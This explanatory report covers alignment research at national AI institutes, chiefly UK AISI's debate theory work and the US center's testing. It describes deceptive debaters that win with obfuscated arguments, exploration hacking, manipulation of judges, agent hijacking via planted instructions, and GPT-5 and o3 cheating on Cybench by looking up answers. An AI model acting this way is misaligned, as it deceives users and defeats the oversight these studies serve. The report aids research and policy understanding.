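# Alignment research at national AI institutes: the UK AI Security Institute's team and its counterparts

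## What national AI institutes do and what counts as alignment research

A national AI institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI systems and advises officials and companies on how to manage them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, as AI safety institutes, and about ten governments now have one or a similar body. Their work centres on testing models, the trained programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Staff get access to a model, set it difficult or dangerous tasks, and report what it can do.

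Alignment is the problem of making AI systems that do what people intend and do not themselves try to cause harm. Most national AI institutes only test AI systems, but a few pay outside researchers to study alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) went further by employing its own alignment theorists from 2024, until the team's leader and several of its researchers left in May and June 2026.

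### Evaluation and alignment research

Evaluation means testing a finished AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Alignment research means work on making systems that behave as people intend. For example, an evaluation team might give a model a thousand tasks in which lying to the user would make the job easier, then calculate how often that model lies. An alignment team might design a training method that makes honesty a model's best strategy. Measuring how often a model lies does not make it more honest, but it may show whether such a method is needed and, after training, whether it worked.

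Many alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model in a new way and look at the results. Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics and computer science to argue that a training method would work, including on systems more capable than today's. The case for theory is that experimenters can only test a method on models that exist, whereas the hardest part of alignment concerns future models whose work people could not easily check. However, theoretical arguments all rest on assumptions about how models learn, which may not hold in real training.

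*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws a similar distinction. It classes "specification", or designing a model to produce the results its makers want, as technical safety, and groups evaluation with the policies and procedures that surround a model.

Testing overlaps with alignment research when testers investigate why a model misbehaved. If a model lies mostly when it expects a reward for finishing a task, testers may rewrite the instructions, remove the reward and look inside the model until they find the cause. They are studying a finished system, but their findings show developers what to change in training. Safety cases can also involve both kinds of work. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose would be acceptably safe.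 It can draw on test results, studies of a model's inner workings, and control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives UK AISI's early work on safety cases as an example of the institute's research.

A workable rule is to classify research as evaluation if it produces a finding about an existing system, and as alignment research if it produces a method for training or overseeing systems so that they behave as intended. Some work fits both categories, such as a paper that traces deception to a feature of training and then tries out a fix.

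### What to ask of each institute

Three questions apply to each institute: whether it does alignment research in-house, meaning with its own staff, whether it pays others to do it, and whether any of that work is theoretical. The answers can differ. A government may fund alignment research at universities while its institute only runs tests, and an institute's staff may experiment with alignment methods without doing any theoretical work.

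Whether an institute can do such research depends on its legal mandate, the body that hosts it, its budget, how many technical staff it has and what it can pay them, and who chooses the research topics. These varied a great deal from the start. In 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute belonged directly to a ministry, the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan's to an agency for promoting information technology. The UK institute had £100 million to last until 2030 and the American one had $10 million for 2024/25, while Japan's funding was unclear. None of the three had regulatory powers, but the EU AI Office, which serves as the European Union's equivalent of an institute, regulates AI across the EU market.

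Pay matters because people who can do alignment research can usually earn far more at an AI company. The choice of topics matters because officials who need an answer about a model due out next month have little reason to commission a proof about systems that do not exist yet.

### The Network and its joint work

Ten of these bodies belong to an international network (the Network). It grew out of a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed but did not become members, and Kenya, which had not signed, joined before the launch. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the US was its first chair.

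According to NIST's fact sheet (2024), the members chose four areas for joint work at the launch: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. Safety research could include alignment, but the joint research agenda that members announced was about synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. Governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for it, including $3.8 million from the US aid agency, $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea and $3 million from the Knight Foundation. One part of the agenda concerns safeguards that stop a model from generating harmful material. These involve changing models, but their aim is to prevent misuse by people, and even a perfectly obedient model would need them.

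Otherwise the members have mostly tested models together, and they have published three of these exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change the results. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages. The participants describe the language tests in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). These tests examined how well safeguards held in languages from Cantonese to Kiswahili, and how well the evaluators did.

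The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. In the Singapore strand, the participants tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two others to judge the agents' behaviour. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that they were more interested in what goes wrong when testing agents than in the models' scores.

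Members have very unequal roles even in testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role in the three testing exercises and found no later exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running models in any of the three, though both translated, annotated and analysed, and Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. The US did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues note that the records cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative.

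At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes the work they were already doing together. The UK also became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gave long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons for the name change. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said the focus would be on helping partners to develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

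### What the members agreed on in 2026

The San Diego talks led in February 2026 to a short statement of consensus, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they begin.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
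- They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should put the main findings in words a non-specialist can follow.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone in the field would dispute these points. The five questions that members left open are more informative, and all concern measurement. Members did not settle whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm), what to put first when money and people are short, how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The American account, NIST's *International Network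 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), adds a national purpose for the participation of the US center, which has changed its name twice since 2025: to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they showed one another their testing tools, discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and planned future guidance. Some had written papers on the questions left open in February. The Singapore institute wrote about testing whole systems. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France advised evaluators with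 few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests. The next round of guidance is to focus particularly on agents.

The Network (NAAIMES) released its first guide for evaluators outside government, *Best Practice* (2026), at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, and deals mostly with tests of capability. It leaves several topics for later, including agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, for example by counting its lies. The guide therefore covers neither the kind of test that bears most directly on alignment nor methods for aligning models.

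None of the Network's published joint programmes, then, concerns alignment methods, but two international efforts outside the Network do. One is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 and that the UK government opened to other governments, philanthropists and companies. The other is a research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a conference that Singapore organised. Casper and Mindermann (2026) drew it up as lead writers with a third colleague and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The agenda separates assessing risk from building trustworthy systems, and the second category includes how to specify what a system is for, build it and verify that it works as specified. One of its priorities is alignment and control methods that still work on models that can recognise when they are being tested.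 Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and of the EU AI Office contributed as individuals. The agenda commits no institute to any research, though its writers hope it will inform research funders.

### What the founders expected

Governments knew about the alignment problem when they created the institutes. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the summit where the UK and US institutes began, they listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of advanced AI. They planned to respond mainly by examining the models more closely. TIME reported at the Network's launch that the British and American governments had founded their institutes to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models. In the Seoul Statement, the signatories praised bodies that "facilitate AI safety research, testing,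 and/or developing guidance", and did not mention alignment research.

Published comparisons from 2024 give much the same list. Araujo and colleagues found three core functions in the British, American and Japanese institutes (research, standards and cooperation), with evaluation central to each. CSIS expected institutes to carry out "foundational technical research" as well as testing and guidance, though this work was further from alignment than the phrase suggests. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists "fundamental" safety research among the activities of both the UK and the US, but its US examples are deepfake detection, model security, best practices and standards. Singapore's entry is closer to alignment because it includes the design of safe models.

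Araujo and colleagues reported in October 2024 that Japan's institute had announced it would do no research and development of its own. They described the research agendas of the British and American institutes as "primarily empirical and problem-oriented rather than theoretical or abstract". UK AISI began its work on alignment theory that same year. Nobody had asked the institutes to work on alignment theory, but the word "research" was broad enough to include it, so much depended on who ran each institute and whom they could hire.

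## The United Kingdom: a theory team inside government, and its departure

At UK AISI, alignment theory began with Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He took the post of research director in December 2023 and started work in April 2024, when most of the institute's technical staff were testing models. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because very few senior researchers worked close to policy. Before accepting, he asked what he would do there if colleagues were already handling evaluations. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

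In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalled that he had joined expecting to give up technical safety research and advise policymakers. But soon after arriving he helped start a team on safety cases, which later split into several teams, including one for alignment. UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had room for this work in its remit, which it describes as understanding advanced AI and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. It had the £100 million that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024. According to *The Alignment Project*, the website of its research fund, it has recruited more than 100 technical staff under a special structure meant to let it work like a start-up.

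### From safety cases to open problems

The alignment team at UK AISI set out its method in a research agenda in May 2025. The agenda started from the view that no known technical safeguard would be reliable on systems beyond human-level general intelligence. Many researchers were working on parts of the problem, but the team thought they tended to pick elegant or easily tested questions and neglect the rest, so it wanted to map everything a solution would need.

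The team used safety case sketches to identify open problems in alignment. For each sketch, it would take a proposed way of aligning AI and write out the argument that a system trained that way would be safe, leaving a gap wherever nobody yet had a proof or an experiment. It would then try to restate each gap as a self-contained problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Finally, it would look for specialists in that field who were not yet working on alignment and pay them to work on the problem. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there were.

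One gap was how to find the inputs on which a model would misbehave. Once the team stated this as a separate problem, researchers who study models' internals had a narrower goal than explaining a whole network, and researchers working on training methods could continue their work by assuming a solution.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general, arguing that researchers have borrowed the name from safety engineering without enough of the practice. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system. The objection applies less to the team's sketches, which were plans for research on systems that did not exist yet.

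### Honesty and asymptotic guarantees

The team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever its overseers most needed to know. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm also involve deceiving someone. People could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, or use it for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, and people can sometimes check it.

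The team hoped to establish an asymptotic guarantee about honesty. Such a guarantee is a proof that a training process will produce a system that meets some specification if the process has enough of certain resources, such as training time, good human data and network capacity. The team saw it as a middle way between relying on tests of today's models and formally proving that a particular system is safe, which may be out of reach.

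Such a guarantee may not specify how much is enough, and it holds only if training converges on the predicted result. When former members of the team launched a non-profit, Sequent, in June 2026, they noted that such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Even a successful proof would usually allow a small rate of errors. Random errors may be tolerable, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose when to fail.

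### Debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The team's main example was debate, which Irving had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human decides who won, and the winner is rewarded in training. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the set of methods that let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

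*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a piece of software. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two narrow their dispute to a single point, such as which version of a library the company uses, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues had shown in 2018 that, with perfect play, this kind of debate lets a judge with little computing power settle problems far too hard for that judge alone, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

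A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters. Beth Barnes found this at OpenAI in experiments where people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. The dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. When the dishonest debater asked where the mistake was, the honest one could only insist that there must be one.

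A cleaner example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater still says it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. In general, a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute, so training could reward lying.

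One way to avoid this problem, which Brown-Cohen and Irving had published with a colleague in 2024, was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, that means documenting how and why every part of the code works, which eliminates most of the saving that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol gives the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator only has to say how probable each subclaim is, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last step a human judgement replaces the estimate.

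Suppose a prover defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold, and neither debater can tell which one is false. The estimator can reject the conclusion by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover's reward is proportional to the error in the estimate, and it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same tactic one level down, the error falls to about one point. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because it has to find a mistake in the estimates and cannot.

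An honest prover also needs protection from an estimator that doubts everything, so the available reward grows each round. An estimator that keeps giving false probabilities will eventually contradict either itself or the human judge, and the honest prover then gains more than it has lost so far.

This protection works only if the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step in an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one bad study would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

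An honest prover with only fragile arguments will lose even when it is right. The estimator can still defeat false arguments, stable or not, so the stability assumption limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a step, so each step can have only a few.

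Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct the theorem. In a version dated July 2026, they state that their original definition of stability made the main result wrong. Three theorists from Austin and Berkeley found and fixed the error and became co-authors. In October, the same three and Brown-Cohen, who works at Google DeepMind, published a better protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which has no co-author from UK AISI. In this protocol, the second debater can either show that an argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, so it does not need to identify which subclaim is false.

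If ρ is 4, the random choice picks a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. Three steps with 99 subclaims each produce nearly a million final claims, but a single run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 300 runs would miss it less than 1% of the time. Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments as long as it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query. To handle fragile but true arguments, theorists will have to drop that assumption or find more structure to exploit.

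The team had hoped that complexity theorists at universities would take up a well-defined problem, and this comes close, although Li and Xun acknowledge American grants rather than the UK's fund. The practical problem is still open. In an interview Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, so researchers can learn little from experiments on them about long debates between much stronger systems.

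### What a developer would have to show

A sound protocol is only part of a safety case. The team published its full argument as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, if the systems play it well enough.
3. The system will behave in much the same way once people are using it.
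4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The team admitted that it was far from being able to make such a case, and it listed problems under every claim. A model might avoid certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Proofs about the best strategy in a game would then be weak evidence of what the model had learned. Human judges might be consistently wrong on some topics, or open to manipulation, and a debater could steer the debate towards those topics. A developer could keep training the model after release to stop its behaviour from drifting, but this would still not make it perfectly honest, which matters wherever a single dishonest answer could do serious damage.

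The team also lacked a formal definition of honesty. Debate rewards correctness, which differs from honesty because an honest system can be wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further difficulty that debaters can follow the rules and answer honestly, yet still disclose information they should not through the debate transcript.

### The Alignment Project

The team set up the Alignment Project to fund work on gaps like these. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian institute. By February 2026, new partners including Australia's institute and Microsoft had brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The largest new contribution it names is £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*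 gives the sum as $7.5 million and describes it as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The £27 million in funding averages £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

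The projects cover much more than debate, and only some are theoretical. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT apply the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make training more predictable. LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

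When it announced the grants, UK AISI promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. The institute now says on the project's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### The departures

In May 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist, announced that he would leave UK AISI and start a non-profit for alignment research. He said he was leaving for family reasons, because his partner was better placed in the United States and he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He called UK AISI his favourite job so far, said he would keep advising it, and invited experienced researchers to apply for his position.

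He left with two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who were among the founders of Sequent, and more of the team's researchers were to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes him as the Alignment Project's head of strategy and operations. Holness-Tofts's departure may help explain why there was no second round.

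Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. In July they announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Its chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks the sum down into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the total is more than four times what the Alignment Project raised for 60 projects. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

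Resolution's founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Irving told Reed that the team at UK AISI tried to build up the field by bringing in more people, and that Resolution will also spend heavily on AI systems that do research. He thinks theory is better suited to automation than experiments are, because a computer can check a proof. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, since models make mistakes and choosing the right definitions still takes human judgement.

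The founders mainly explained why they preferred independence to joining an AI company, where they feared being drawn into the same few lines of research and finding it harder to speak out if alignment proved intractable. Their case for independence was not a complaint about government, and Irving said UK AISI had been less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, and only somewhat more so as it grew.

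Irving does think some of the institute's work benefits from being in government. Researchers there are close to national security staff and policymakers, and they get a hearing from other governments, some of which listen only to governments. Irving found that officials abroad took more notice of independent testers' findings when UK AISI presented them along with its own. Tests of dangerous capabilities and policy advice gain most from these advantages. Other work at the institute, he wrote, was good simply because talented people were doing it independently of the companies. Alignment theory seems to belong mostly to this second kind, since a proof about debate is equally useful whether it comes from a charity or a ministry. The fund does benefit from being in government, because a government could bring rival companies and other governments into one coalition.

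### What remains at UK AISI

The institute still has an alignment team, at least in name. In October 2026 AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a vacancy on that team for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. The institute was also hiring for an "alignment red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It was inviting expressions of interest from research directors too, the rank at which Irving joined. He had warned that the institute finds talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones.

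Staff have also done alignment research that is experimental rather than theoretical. Irving described work by David Africa at UK AISI, who found that training models to be consistent can make their written reasoning harder to follow. Lighter training, which only matches statistics between different modes of behaviour, seems to avoid this problem.

Irving also told 80,000 Hours about experiments at Anthropic in which a model trained on tasks where it could cheat began to misbehave in other ways. UK AISI did similar work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. His explanation is that a model learns from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together, so training that changes one trait can change others.

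Such experiments help explain why models misbehave, a question that testing and alignment research share. The two vacancies concern the risks and weaknesses of AI systems, and neither is for a theorist. The theoretical work that set UK AISI apart now continues mainly at Resolution, at universities and in the 60 projects the institute funded.

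## The United States: a center for testing and standards

In April 2024, the month Irving started at UK AISI, the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, Irving's co-author on debate, as head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. Testing has remained the institute's main work under all three of its names.

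### Three names

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had set up the institute in November 2023 after President Joe Biden called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the institute was to develop scientific benchmarks for assessing risk, promote best practices and guide responsible innovation. A year later, the institute formed a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with experts from departments including defence, energy and homeland security. NIST reports that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

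President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop judged that the center's main role was "more or less the same." It would evaluate AI's capabilities and vulnerabilities and be industry's point of contact in government. Dropping the word "safety" does not seem to have ended any alignment research, since the institute had concentrated on testing from the start.

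A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center most of its detailed instructions, assigning it seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, groups these tasks into security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, the science of measurement, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. Its example projects include testing how easily attackers can trick a model, checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, and measuring political bias in foreign models.

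The second renaming followed an executive order, signed by Trump on 29 September 2026, that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, so the order changed only the vocabulary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). By 12 October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

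NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's home page, now lists six tasks:

- Develop guidance on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.
- Assess American and rival systems, the spread of foreign ones and the state of international competition.
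- Look for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off).
- Coordinate testing with other federal agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and seeking American dominance of international standards.

For its second task, the center is to concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That leaves out most of what alignment theorists study, since nobody can yet demonstrate the risks of future systems.

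### Five priorities, without alignment

In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented the center's five focus areas to its outside advisers: supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, shaping an international environment that favours American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Alignment research is not among them. The slides use the word "alignment" to mean NIST's own compliance with the Action Plan, or whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points.

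The center's projects on secure deployment deal mainly with outside attackers, though the term could also cover making sure that a model has no harmful aims of its own. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an automated attacker that uses evolutionary search, which generates many attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them again. Staff measure how much searching it takes to break each model.

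Preventing hijacking would meet part of the definition of alignment, because a hijacked agent no longer does what its user intends. But the harmful intention belongs to the attacker. A model could resist every planted instruction and still deceive its user because of its training, and the center's automated attacker would not detect this.

### Assessments of Chinese models

Much of the center's published work assesses Chinese models, especially open-weight ones. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the center tested it on cyberattacks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it was behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which the center had tested earlier. The center went on to assess DeepSeek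 V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

The center worked with UK AISI to assess the next Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before anyone could download the model, the two institutes posted their findings on its risks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

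A second test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across four subnetworks. The evaluators made the network vulnerable on purpose and gave K3 initial access to it. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, so a real attack would probably be harder.

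The exercise tested K3's capability, giving officials an early estimate of what a criminal might do with the model and a comparison between Chinese and American developers. Because the evaluators directed the model to attack, they learned nothing about whether it would attack without instructions, and they had no reason to look for ways to make it less willing to attack.

### The statistics of evaluations

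NIST AI 800-3, the center's guidance on statistics, is more theoretical, but the theory is about measurement. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test many times and always gets the same 70 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Adding questions would narrow that range, but rerunning the same test would not.

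The guidance recommends considering generalized linear mixed models for such estimates. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability of a right answer, a is ability and d is difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 1. The evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution, estimates how much they vary, and uses this to predict results on questions the model has not seen. The method can give more precise estimates of uncertainty than simple averages, but only if the equation has the right form.

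Alignment researchers could use all of this, for example to estimate from 100 test situations how often a model would lie in others.

### The work closest to alignment

The center has directly studied one kind of misbehaviour, in which agents get good scores on tests by means the designers did not intend. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* examines cases of this, including some on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent proves its success by submitting a hidden string of text. Transcripts showed that OpenAI's GPT-5 three times solved a challenge with an answer it had found online, and that the company's o3 did so once. NIST lists nine other models with no such cases.

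Alignment researchers care about this behaviour because a model that learns to pass a test without doing what the tester intended may do the same in training. However, there are only four cases, and an agent with internet access may not know that looking up the answer is forbidden. The study counts as evaluation because its immediate lesson is for evaluators, whose scores will be too high if they do not read the transcripts.

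Some of the center's other work does lead to changes in models. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both institutes help Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities. The center has also asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can access, and received about 400 submissions. Such limits would also contain a misaligned agent, so this work overlaps with control research. Research on detecting backdoors could likewise help expose a model with hidden aims, whatever their source. The center's stated purpose in each case is security, and none of these projects includes a proposal for training a model to be honest or to want what its users want.

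### Federal research outside the center

The Action Plan is better evidence that the US government is interested in alignment. It called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA together with the center and the National Science Foundation. The plan warned that developers do not understand how their models work, which makes the models hard to trust in defence and wherever lives are at stake.

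How much of such a programme would be alignment research depends on what work it funds. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, counts when researchers use it to check a model's goals or to supervise its training. Control does not count, because it does not make a model better aligned. Robustness mostly means resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model fail, so it belongs with security unless the aim is to keep a model behaving well in unfamiliar situations.

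The plan's recommendations also came with no funding. A House subcommittee examined the plan in January 2026 to inform future legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The center's slides from March 2026 match its projects to items in the plan, and the DARPA programme is not among them.

American support for this kind of research does not depend on the center. The National Science Foundation began a grant programme on safe machine-learning systems in 2023, before the country had an institute, with help from Coefficient Giving. Li and Xun, who improved the debate protocol, also acknowledge American grants. The center is one small body, so its lack of alignment research is a poor measure of what the whole government funds.

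### Money, leadership and publication

The center would struggle to add a research programme at its present size. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. That matches its predecessor's funding for 2024/25 and is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. The story calls the center "tiny" and mentions departures. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

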